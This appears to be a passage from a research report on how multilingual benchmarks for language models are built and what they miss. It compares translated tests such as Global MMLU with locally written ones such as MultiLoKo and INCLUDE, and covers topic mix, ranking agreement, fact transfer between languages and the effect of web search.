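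Tests with similar names can cover different mixes of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a language model to label the questions in many benchmarks by subject. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 76.1% of KMMLU, a Korean test in the style of MMLU, while more than half of the English MMLU concerned the humanities and social sciences. A model equally good in both languages could therefore score differently on the two tests because of their subjects. Whether the difference in subjects reverses which language scores higher depends on the model's accuracy in each subject. *INCLUDE* (2024), the collection of local exam questions, warns that differences in subjects and exam difficulty complicate direct comparisons between languages.

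A reversal is impossible if the tests have the same mix of questions, or if the model's accuracy on its worst topic in one language is higher than on its best topic in the other. In the example, the ranges overlap, at 40–80% in P and 45–85% in Q. Reversals are probably uncommon: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations with randomly generated data in which they occurred less than about 3% of the time. But scores can mislead without a reversal. If 70% of the questions in Q were easy, the model would score 73% in Q and 72% in P, which would hide most of its five-point advantage in Q.

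The usual remedy is to give each kind of question the same weight in both languages. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the model would score 60% in P and 65% in Q, which correctly shows the five-point difference. This method is right for comparing a model's skill in two languages but not the service it gives, because it removes any real difference in what the two communities ask.

### When the problem disappears

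Coincidences aside, a benchmark score equals the usage-weighted score only if the test has the same topic mix as the community's requests or the model is equally accurate on every topic. A translated test can match every community's topic mix only if all communities have the same mix, and evidence from chat logs suggests that they do not. If the model were 88% accurate on every topic, its usage-weighted score would be 88% for any topic mix.

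Between these extremes, the size of the problem depends on how much the topic mix and the accuracy vary:

largest possible mix part = share of requests that differs between the communities × difference in accuracy between the best and worst topics

The share of requests about local institutions is 45 percentage points higher in L than in English. Accuracy on that topic, averaged over the two languages, is 39 points lower than on the other topics, and 0.45 × 39 again gives the 17.55 points.

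Real differences in accuracy seem to be smaller than that. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and sorted them by the kind of knowledge they need. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three of the models tested, averaged over languages, with each question in its original language.

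| Kind of knowledge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere, such as mathematics | 81.1 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Different in each country, such as speed limits | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Widely documented facts about a region | 86.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Facts found mainly in local sources | 75.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 |

Across these models and GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy was on average 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts. If the invented example used this difference instead of 39 points and kept the same topic mixes, the part of the gap due to topic mix would be about 6.5 points. If only 10% of requests differed between the communities, that part would be about 1.5 points. The example therefore probably exaggerates the problem, though 6.5 points would still be more than three times the benchmark gap.

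These estimates are rough because exam questions differ from what people ask chatbots, and because GPT-5.5 did the sorting. Two human annotators labelled a sample of 100 questions without seeing GPT-5.5's labels, and agreed with them about 80% of the time. Newer models may also have caught up on local facts.

Other studies have changed the mix of questions directly. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested 15 models with downloadable weights on sets of 1,000 questions drawn in four mixes. A model's accuracy varied with the mix by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and by up to 7.3 points. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, combines cases from five sources. Leaving out one source changed some models' scores by up to 13.5 points, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Pooled scores may therefore be a better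 guide to which model is best than to how well any model serves a particular group.

The effect also depends on the test. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed questions from over-represented topics. Total scores changed substantially on benchmarks where models' accuracy was uneven across topics and stayed comparatively stable on those where it was even.

Matching the topics may not be enough if the difficulty differs within them. For example, a test with the right share of law questions could still overstate how well a model serves speakers of L if they mostly ask about company mergers and the test mostly covers parking fines. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that when two models are compared, the closer a test's spread of difficulty is to that of the intended use, the less the test can distort the difference between their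 scores.

### When people adapt to the model

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed mix of topics, but people may ask more about a topic once a model gets better at it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) divides the performance difference between an old and a new model into two effects. The common-prompt effect is the change in performance on the requests people sent to the old model. The composition effect is the further change caused by people sending different requests to the new one. If a negative composition effect outweighs a positive common-prompt effect, the new model can perform better on a fixed set of requests and still do worse in actual use.

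Suppose a new model raises accuracy on local institutions in L from 50% to 60% and stays at 88% on everything else. With the old mix of requests, its usage-weighted score rises from 69% to 74%. Speakers of L notice the improvement, and questions about local institutions grow from 50% to 70% of their requests. The score then becomes 0.30 × 88 + 0.70 × 60 = 68.4%, slightly below the original 69%, even though the new model is at least as accurate on every topic. Developers should therefore keep the topic mix fixed when comparing versions and use an up-to-date mix when describing current service.

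## Which topics does a translated benchmark bring with it?

A translated benchmark covers the same topics as the original test. In MMLU, the source of many multilingual tests, about a third of the subjects are scientific or technical, and most questions that require knowledge of a particular place are about the United States or Europe. Test makers can delete those questions after translation, but the benchmark will still lack the topics that MMLU never covered.

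### How annotators labelled MMLU

Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. This gave them 2,850 questions, a fifth of the full test. Two hundred annotators, some of them paid professionals and others community members, read the English originals and marked whether a correct answer required any of three kinds of knowledge:

- **Cultural knowledge** concerns the beliefs, values, customs and art of a particular group. Examples include the meaning of coloured powder in the Hindu festival of Holi and, less obviously, philosophical ideas such as Hume's account of practical reason.
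- **Geographic knowledge** concerns a particular region, including its landmarks, history, laws and units of measurement, such as miles and gallons.
- **Dialect knowledge** concerns regional English, such as the British phrase "Bob's your uncle".

At least three annotators judged each question, and a tag counted if half or more of them chose it. The researchers called a question culturally sensitive if it had at least one tag and culturally agnostic, or neutral, if it had none.

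The sample weights every subject equally, but the full test has many more questions on some subjects than on others, so the share of sensitive questions may differ between the two.

The labels also involve much judgement. Thellmann and colleagues examined the votes on 400 of the questions, half of them labelled sensitive, and found that the annotators agreed unanimously on only 36%. On another 15.5%, the annotators split evenly between saying that the question required one kind of special knowledge and saying that it required none. Singh and colleagues' rule counts such ties as sensitive, so a stricter rule would have produced a smaller share of sensitive questions. These 400 questions come only from subjects with both sensitive and neutral questions, so disagreement was probably less common in the whole sample.

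### What the sensitive questions are about

Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) were culturally sensitive. Just over half of these required only geographic knowledge, about a third required only cultural knowledge, most of the rest required both, and very few required knowledge of a dialect.

Of the questions tagged with a single region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe, a total of 84.9%. Of the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian culture and 1.1% about African culture.

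Two thirds of the sensitive questions, or about 530, need some geographic knowledge. If the regional shares hold for all of them, about 450 concern North America or Europe, and about 80, less than 3% of the sample, concern Africa, Asia, South America or Oceania.

One accounting question, for example, asks when the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American trade rules, treats a seller as implicitly guaranteeing that goods suit the buyer's purpose. A shopkeeper in Nairobi might have the same problem with a supplier, but the answer would depend on Kenyan law.

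Most of the sensitive questions come from a few kinds of subject, as these figures from Singh and colleagues show.

| Subject group | Questions in sample | Sensitive questions | Share of all sensitive questions | Share of all neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 3% | 45% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 56% | 10% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 26% | 19% |
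| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 2% | 16% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 5% | 8% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 8% | 2% |

Every sampled question in two subjects, World Religions and Moral Scenarios, was sensitive. The instructions for Moral Scenarios are to judge by "moral standards in the US", and translators keep this phrase in every language.

The label "sensitive" or "neutral" shows whether a question depends on a particular culture or place, but not who would want the answer. A sensitive question may still be useful to people elsewhere. For example, a philosophy student in Nairobi may well want to know about Hume. And people may not ask about the topics of neutral questions, which include truth tables in formal logic and the number of replications in a statistical simulation.

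A high share of sensitive questions can be a strength when the questions are about the country where most speakers of the language live. Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 apply similar labels to locally written tests. It marked 95% of the questions in the Danish citizenship and residence exams as sensitive, and 98% of those in a test of facts about Sweden.

### Do the sensitive questions change the rankings?

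Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, then separately on the neutral and sensitive questions. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, moving 3.7 places in total, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive questions.

The effect varied by language. In Portuguese, no model changed rank on the neutral questions, but nine did on the sensitive ones. In Chinese, four models changed rank on the neutral questions and twelve on the sensitive ones. In Lithuanian, only two models changed rank even on the sensitive questions. In French, Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the sensitive questions, while Aya Expanse 32B and Command R each rose two. Cohere, whose research lab led the study, makes both Aya Expanse 32B and Command R.

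The researchers conclude that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings, but part of the difference between the rankings would appear even if culture had no effect. Neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the overall ranking. The sensitive set is also less than half as large, so chance affects its ranking more.

The sensitive and neutral sets also differ in subject. Models generally did better on the sensitive questions. The large open models averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the neutral ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many science and medical questions in the neutral set, which models found harder. In Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version of the test, they balanced the two kinds of question within each subject, and models then did better on the neutral questions. A model can therefore move up the ranking on sensitive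 questions because it is better at history than at physics.

The changes are also fairly small. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a total movement of 7.3 places means that roughly four to seven of those pairs (4% to 8%) switched order.

Thellmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of sensitive and neutral MMLU questions. They tested 29 models in English and five Nordic and Baltic languages and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.91 means that about 4.5% of model pairs were in a different order, which is similar to Singh and colleagues' result. Agreement was high partly because the models ranged from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, which made many pairs easy to rank on any test.

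Someone choosing between models would therefore usually make the same choice with either set of MMLU questions. But both sets come from the same American-centred test, so this doesn't show whether the choice would be the same on topics that MMLU leaves out.

### What removing sensitive questions achieves

Some test makers remove culturally sensitive questions. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, excludes every question that GPT-4o flagged as sensitive. This makes comparisons between languages fairer. A model's score in Thai, for instance, depends less on how much Thai text about American history it has seen, and more on whether it can apply its knowledge of widely shared subjects in Thai.

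However, it is hard to decide which questions to remove. When human experts checked MuBench's labels, they flagged far fewer questions than GPT-4o had. By contrast, Thellmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified only 61.7% of the sensitive questions in a held-out MMLU sample, even after they had adjusted its instructions to catch clues such as dollar prices and imperial units.

Deleting questions about the United States does not add any about Kenya or Thailand, a larger problem that would remain even if the labels were perfect. In Global MMLU's sample, removing the sensitive questions raises the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 33% to 45% and cuts the humanities from 23% to 10%. The remaining test is more technical, and may or may not be closer to what people in a community ask about.

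Removing a benchmark's questions on US and European institutions makes the test more neutral, but the developer then knows less about the service that either community gets. In the previous section's invented comparison of English and language L, only science questions would remain. The benchmark scores and usage-weighted scores would not change, but the test would cover only 40% of requests in L instead of 50%, so the possible range for L's usage-weighted score would widen from 44–94% to about 35–95%. For English, it would widen from 85.5–90.5% to 45–95%.

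Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for sensitive questions and for the rest, but they acknowledge that labelling questions as sensitive "does not guarantee cultural inclusion". A score for sensitive questions in Swahili would mostly measure how well a model answers questions in Swahili about the United States and Europe.

### How one contributor can shape a test

The topics of a test depend on the people who write the original questions. For example, paid contributors wrote the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's English test of factual knowledge (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models had to be wrong. A second contributor then answered each question independently, and the researchers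 kept the question only if the two contributors' answers matched.

These rules make the questions hard to answer and easy to mark, but they do not require that anyone would want to know the answers. They also allow a contributor to reuse a successful formula. *Whose Facts Count?*, an audit from September 2026, found that 117 of the questions, or 2.7% of the test, ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had earlier counted 119 such questions, along with eight about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about episodes of the cartoon *South Park*.

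The audit traces the Colombian questions to one contributor. This is plausible, but Haas and colleagues note that OpenAI did not publish contributor identifiers, so it remains an inference.

SimpleQA is narrower than a count of the countries it covers would suggest. The audit found 362 questions about the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and all but 11 of those are about founding dates. A high score on the Colombian questions is almost no evidence of how well a model answers Colombians' questions about schools, taxes or health care. The rest of the Global South accounts for 5.4% of the test.

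Repeated questions can distort a test's coverage without changing overall scores much. When Haas and colleagues removed similar questions and those with the same sources, the test shrank from 4,326 questions to 2,664, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.1% to 54.4%. That drop may be partly because they preferred to keep questions that leading models had got wrong.

The audit's counts are more reliable than its broader conclusions. The audit scored each question on six kinds of cultural narrowness, using software for the first round. Two people then independently scored 52 questions. Even after they discussed their differences, their agreement on two of the six scales was worse than chance.

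The audit also claims that every SimpleQA question requires English-language sources, but its own scores contradict this. All 4,326 questions scored 1, which means that the sources are mainly English but alternatives exist. A score of 2 would mean that only English sources can provide the answer. The audit itself lists 72 links to Spanish Wikipedia pages about Colombian municipalities.

Test makers can also start from what people want to know. For the factual-recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), researchers collected questions that reflected the interests of many users. They then kept only those that were difficult for models and answerable from Wikipedia, so the test's mix of topics differs from what users ask. A question that is common among Yoruba speakers could also be left out because it is too rare among users overall.

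### Whose questions Chatbot Arena counts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions and vote on the answers, so its topic mix depends on who visits. The audit sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of Arena data. As mentioned earlier, English accounted for 76.3% of the sample, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the sample and an estimated 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each, though together they account for an estimated 14.3% of internet users.

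If the votes have a similar mix of languages, a large improvement in a model's Hindi would hardly affect its place in a pooled ranking. But the data are from 2023, and the mix may have changed since. Internet users are also an imperfect comparison, because many people whose main language is not English write to chatbots in English. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not why Hindi appears only once in 600 conversations.

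### Science and mathematics as shared topics

Defenders of translated tests can reply that much of the material in these tests is the same everywhere. A quadratic equation has the same solutions in Yoruba as in English, and asking the same question in both languages is the simplest way to check whether a model can solve it in each.

This argument applies well to part of MMLU. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 33% of the sample that Singh and colleagues labelled, and medicine another 12%. Almost all of these questions are neutral, as are 72% of the sample overall. Some local exams are also mostly neutral. GPT-5.2 marked only 14% of the questions in a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams as sensitive, half the share in MMLU.

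The argument is weaker for SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues classified 858 questions, or 20%, as science and technology. The benchmark tests factual recall rather than scientific reasoning. One question asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

Subjects shared across countries can also raise local questions. Of the 350 medical questions in the MMLU sample, 331 are neutral, including one about why blood tests for vitamins and minerals can mislead when a patient has an infection, which is useful to know in any country. But a patient who asks which local clinic offers these tests and whether public insurance pays for them needs information that a translated medical exam does not cover.

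## How much do results change when questions are written locally?

A model's score in one language can change by more than 20 points when locally written questions replace translated ones. The ranking of models usually changes much less, although it changed considerably in one test of facts about Sweden. The best figures for individual languages come from models released in 2024, so the differences may be smaller now. However, 2026 models still do worse on facts found mainly in local sources.

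### How MultiLoKo compares the two kinds of question

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, made the most direct comparison. Their benchmark has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including English. They built it in five steps:

1. They took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language from 2016 to 2021 and sampled passages of about 3,000 characters.
2. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube). The researchers dropped every topic rated above 3.
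3. Native speakers wrote difficult questions about the passages, each with one short correct answer.
4. Annotators from another company reviewed the questions, and two more people then answered each one. If either of them disputed the original answer or found the question ambiguous, the researchers discarded it.
5. Translators put the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. The researchers also made machine translations of both sets.

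Each language other than English therefore has two tests. In Bengali, for example, one test covers topics such as a local radio station, and the other consists of questions that English speakers wrote about their own topics. The locality effect is the difference between a model's scores on the two:

locality effect = score on locally written questions − score on translated questions

If a model scores 30% on the Bengali topics and 40% on the translated questions, the locality effect is −10 points. In this case, the translated test overstates what the model knows about local topics. The paper's chart and metric summary use this sign convention, but one passage in the text reverses it.

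An answer counts as correct only if it matches a listed answer word for word, which keeps scores low. The published results cover half of the questions, the 250 per language about more popular pages. The researchers hold back the other half so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

### Large effects, with an average near zero

Hupkes and Bogoychev, who work at Meta, tested 11 models, including Meta's own Llama models. The table shows the three with the highest scores.

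| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on local questions (%) | 34.4 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| Average locality effect (points) | +0.36 | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| Lowest effect in any language | −21 | −13 | −22 |
| Highest effect in any language | +15 | +17 | +14 |
| Standard deviation across languages | 9 | 7 | 8 |

GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on the translated test than on the locally written one in one language, and 14 points lower in another. These differences almost cancel out across all 30 languages, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the source of the questions makes no difference.

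The lowest and highest effects exaggerate what to expect in any one language, because they are the most extreme of 30 results. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the differences, is a better guide. It is between seven and nine points, calculated from the margins of error that Hupkes and Bogoychev report. Some of this is due to chance, since each test has only 250 questions, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of no more than about four points.

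Which languages a model handles worst also depends on the test. For each model, the researchers ranked the languages by score on the local questions and again on the translated ones. The rank correlation between the two lists (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.64 for GPT-4o. A developer deciding which languages to improve first would therefore often make different choices using the translated test than using the local one.

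The local test might not have led to the right choice, because the locality effect also depends on how hard the local writers made their questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that models did well in Tagalog because its questions were simpler.

When Google Translate replaced the human translators, every model's average score fell, by 4.5 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Poor translation lowered scores fairly consistently, whereas changing the topics raised them in some languages and lowered them in others.

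Newer models do better on at least part of the benchmark. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) measured how well models could answer MultiLoKo's English questions in other languages and gave GPT-5 a score of 65.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1. It did not use the questions written in the other languages, so its results can't be used to calculate the locality effect for these models.

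### Do the same models come out on top?

In MultiLoKo, all 11 models ranked in the same order on the local and the translated questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated tests may be suitable for comparing models but less so for judging performance in individual languages.

In Global MMLU, by contrast, some models changed places between culturally sensitive and neutral questions. This may be because Global MMLU ranked models separately in each language, while the MultiLoKo ranking uses each model's average over all languages. A model that gains in Hindi and loses in Turkish can keep the same average. MultiLoKo's models were also mostly easy to tell apart, with average local scores from 2.5% to 34.4%. The top three were within half a point of each other, though, and may have kept their order by luck.

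For someone choosing a model for one language, the ranking within that language matters more. In 2026, Thellmann and colleagues compared the rankings of 29 models on seven local tests with their rankings on MMLU questions machine-translated into the same languages with DeepL. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings). The third column converts tau into the approximate share of model pairs whose order differed between the two tests, ignoring ties.

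| Local test | Kendall's tau | Pairs in a different order | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5.5% | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 6% | 5 |
| Lithuanian exams from INCLUDE | 0.87 | 6.5% | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 7.5% | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 9% | 3 |
| Estonian exams from INCLUDE | 0.72 | 14% | 3 |
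| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 24.5% | 3 |

On most of these tests, the translated questions gave nearly the same ranking as the local ones. Even the Norwegian quizzes and Danish exams, which contain many questions about local matters, agreed fairly well with MMLU. Agreement was lowest for facts about Sweden, where the two tests ordered almost a quarter of the pairs differently.

High agreement can simply mean that large, capable models do well on every test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether a model's translated MMLU score helps predict its local score when we already know the model's size and its reading comprehension score in the language.

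- For the Swedish, Lithuanian and Norwegian tests and the Estonian school exams, it clearly did. In the Swedish exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models.
- For the Danish exams and the Estonian exams from INCLUDE, the evidence was weaker and depended on which families of models the researchers included.
- For the facts about Sweden, the translated score made no significant difference.

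The result for Sweden fits the idea that a translated test is a poor measure of what models know about local facts. But the Swedish test was also the only one in which models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and the researchers could not tell whether the local facts or the answer format explained the result. The low agreement for the Estonian exams from INCLUDE may be partly due to chance, because that set has only 224 questions.

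Even a ranking based on local questions can mislead if it averages scores across languages. On the exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected in 91 languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score. It came first in 55 languages. Another model scored higher in the other 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The model with the highest average is therefore often a reasonable choice for a given language, but not always the best one.

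*MSQA* reports larger changes. One version of Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked second among the models compared on SimpleQA, the English test of factual knowledge, but eighth on MSQA's questions about local culture. The two tests differ in language as well as topic, because MSQA's questions are in 11 language groups, so the comparison cannot show how the model would have ranked on a translation of SimpleQA.

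### Agreement with users' judgements

Researchers can also check which of two tests agrees better with people's opinions of the models. Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their benchmark scores and by their Chatbot Arena ratings, which were based on visitors' votes up to 30 December 2024.

For Chinese, the researchers compared three tests of general knowledge. CMMLU, which consists of questions from Chinese exams, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for the Chinese version of Global MMLU.

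In their summary, Wu and colleagues generalise this result, saying that localised benchmarks agree better with "local human judgments". However, the figures come from one local test in one language, and the judges were visitors to a single website rather than a representative sample of Chinese speakers. With only 30 models, the correlations are also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 runs from about 0.43 to 0.84, which includes the figures for both translated tests.

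Some translated tests correlated more strongly with these ratings than CMMLU did. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.82 for ARC, a translated set of science questions, and 0.86 for MGSM, the translated mathematics problems. Both tests also had correlations above 0.7 in French, German, Spanish and Russian, where correlations for the two versions of MMLU ranged from 0.30 to 0.42. At least for predicting these ratings, the skill a test measures seems to matter more than whether its questions were written locally.

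This may be because many people who vote on Chatbot Arena ask for reasoning or code. A test can predict their votes well without measuring whether a model knows local facts, such as how to renew a driving licence in Chengdu.

### Local and general questions in the same language

*INCLUDE*, the collection of local exam questions, has no translated counterpart, so it cannot be used to measure a locality effect. It does allow comparisons between subjects within a language, where scores can differ widely in ways an overall score does not show. GPT-4o answered about 77% of the questions correctly across 44 languages. In Greek it averaged 71.3% but scored 54.1% on medical licensing questions. In Persian it scored 43.2% on professional certification exams and over 66% on geography and sociology.

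Local content is only one possible reason for these differences. Mathematics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere, were among GPT-4o's weakest subjects.

History allows a fairer comparison because some exams cover the region's own history and others cover world history. On a set of 11,148 questions, GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language the researchers compared except Telugu. Part of this difference could still come from harder questions, since examiners may ask for more detail about their own country's past.

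*Beyond translation*, a news article about the benchmark from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the project, gives an example of what such a weakness could mean for users. Someone asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic rules and gets an answer in fluent Greek based on British law. A translated test could show that the model writes good Greek and knows some law, but it would not reveal this mistake unless it included a question about Greek traffic rules.

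### Little text, and text about other places

Language models learn most of their facts from text, much of it from the web, so they are likely to be weak on topics that people rarely write about online. A model's training data may include thousands of pages about American tax law, for instance, but only a few about land registration in Ghana.

Romanou and colleagues looked for facts that models seem to lack altogether. They translated every question into English and counted those on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% of the questions about region-specific facts. The share exceeded 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest in Ghana and Nigeria.

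English is the official language of both countries, so a shortage of text about a place can be a problem even where many people write in a well-served language. Some of these questions may also have been unanswerable because the answer key was wrong or the translation was poor.

A small experiment in *MSQA* also suggests that training text matters. It compared two models of about 1.7 billion parameters each on 84 questions about French culture. CroissantLLM, which is oriented towards French, answered 11 correctly (13.1%), and Qwen3, a general multilingual model, answered three (3.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

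A model can also learn less about a region than the amount of text in the local language suggests. Many web pages in smaller languages are translations, often by machine, of material such as software manuals, product descriptions and articles about foreign celebrities. A model can learn Swahili vocabulary and grammar from these pages without learning anything about Kenya or Tanzania.

If much of the training text is of this kind, the model will probably do better on a translated test than on local questions, because the training text and the test both cover topics first written about elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because few developers publish the mix of topics in their training data for each language.

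### Facts that stay in one language

A model can also know a fact and fail to use it when the question is in another language. Hupkes and Bogoychev measured this by asking the locally written questions in both the original language and English. They call the difference the mother tongue effect:

mother tongue effect = score in the original language − score on the same questions in English

The locality effect compares different questions in the same language, while the mother tongue effect compares the same questions in different languages. Differences in difficulty between question sets therefore do not affect the mother tongue effect.

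The strongest models did better when questions were in the original language than in English, on average by 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. If models could use everything they know in every language, we would expect the opposite, because they generally handle English best. For the Hindi questions, however, models generally did better in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent 24-point difference is a measurement error, because the marking software rejected most of its English answers for not following the required format.

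The researchers also checked whether models answered the same questions correctly in both languages. Of the questions that a model got right in at least one language, even the best models got only 46% right in both.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, these averages imply roughly the following results for every 100 local questions:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct in both languages | 20 |
| Correct only in the original language | 15 |
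| Correct only in English | 8 |
| Correct in neither | 57 |

If Gemini could answer in the local language every question it answered correctly in English, its score would rise from about 35% to 43%, and it would still not answer most questions correctly. Facts it couldn't produce in either language were therefore a larger problem in this test than facts it could produce only in English, though the strict marking probably makes the figure in the last row too high.

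Romanou and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 models. The table shows how many points three models gained when they answered exam questions in the original language instead of English.

| Kind of knowledge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere, such as mathematics | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Different in each country, such as speed limits | 8.0 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
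| Widely documented facts about a region | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Facts found mainly in local sources | 11.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 gained most on facts found mainly in local sources, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained most on knowledge that differs between countries. Not all of the gain reflects how models store knowledge. Even the mathematics and science questions were easier in the original language, probably in part because GPT-5.5 made the English translations and people did not check all of them. Subtracting this general difference leaves an extra gain of 5.2 to 6.4 points for facts found mainly in local sources. Questions about national rules can also lose context in translation. A Spanish question about speed limits at least suggests a Spanish-speaking country, but its English translation may give no clue to the country.

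By contrast, 18 of 20 models with downloadable weights did better in English on questions about a particular region, by up to 11 points. Asking in the local language seems to help only if the model handles that language well. Otherwise, a user may get a better answer by asking in English, even about local matters.

### Testing whether facts cross between languages

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem alone. It uses subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, on the assumption that models would have seen little about them in the other 11. One subject is Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Models are asked who dubs Pitt's characters in German films, first in German and then in the other languages.

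The researchers used Google's Gemini to write questions from such articles and to mark the models' answers. Human annotators checked the questions, removed those about general knowledge, and added details that readers elsewhere would need, such as that Ambev is a Brazilian brewing company. The final test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

When Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer a question in its source language, it answered correctly in 65% of cases across the 12 languages. GPT-4o reached 67%, and four smaller open models ranged from 17% to 40%. Models transferred facts most easily between languages with the same script. Indonesian is unrelated to German or Spanish but shares their Latin alphabet, and models transferred facts between it and these languages about as easily as among the European ones.

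Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 79% on facts from Hindi sources but only 60% when it had to answer in Hindi. This problem would therefore affect Hindi speakers more than people asking about India in other languages.

A larger model is not automatically better at sharing facts between languages. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the share of known facts that models could use in other languages rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but only by about seven points more with a further fivefold increase in size. The largest models still answered more questions correctly, mainly because they knew more facts in the source languages.

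*Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% on the same test and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78%. It suggests that much of the rise probably comes from better knowledge in the source language rather than better sharing of it between languages.

Reasoning time also makes a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45% with its reasoning mode switched off, 21 points lower than with it on. This suggests that some facts are available in every language but take extra reasoning to recall. Someone using a free or fast version of a chatbot may therefore get worse answers to local questions than a benchmark score with full reasoning would indicate.

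### Does web search close the gap?

Many chatbots can now search the web instead of relying on their training data. Search can close much of the gap if it finds the right page, even one in another language.

Goldman and colleagues tested this in stages with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Answering from memory, the model could use 62% of the facts it could produce in the source language. Specifying which language to draw on raised the figure to 70%, and adding the Wikipedia article's title raised it to 76%. When the researchers supplied the article's original text, the figure reached 96%. The model could read the foreign text and answer in the user's language, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

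In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built WALDO, a benchmark of about 12,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia. For each question, they gave the model an English article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They chose facts too recent for the model to have learned in training, and varied only the language of the question.

In the first experiment, only the non-English article contained the answer. The language of the question made little or no difference to the accuracy of the five commercial models, including GPT-5.5. Three smaller open models answered correctly 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English. The stronger models can therefore use a Bengali page to answer a question asked in English, if the system has found the page.

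Local information can be hard to find through web search. *MSQA* gave several models standard web search results before they answered questions about local culture. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained four to five points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 remained at 18.5%. The paper attributes the limited gains to search engines indexing many local sources poorly and models sometimes failing to use the evidence they receive.

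They also tried translating the questions into English. This gave the following scores, in per cent:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| Question in English | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Search helped by about five points when the question was in its original language, but added almost nothing when it was in English. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so the answers were not easy to find in English.

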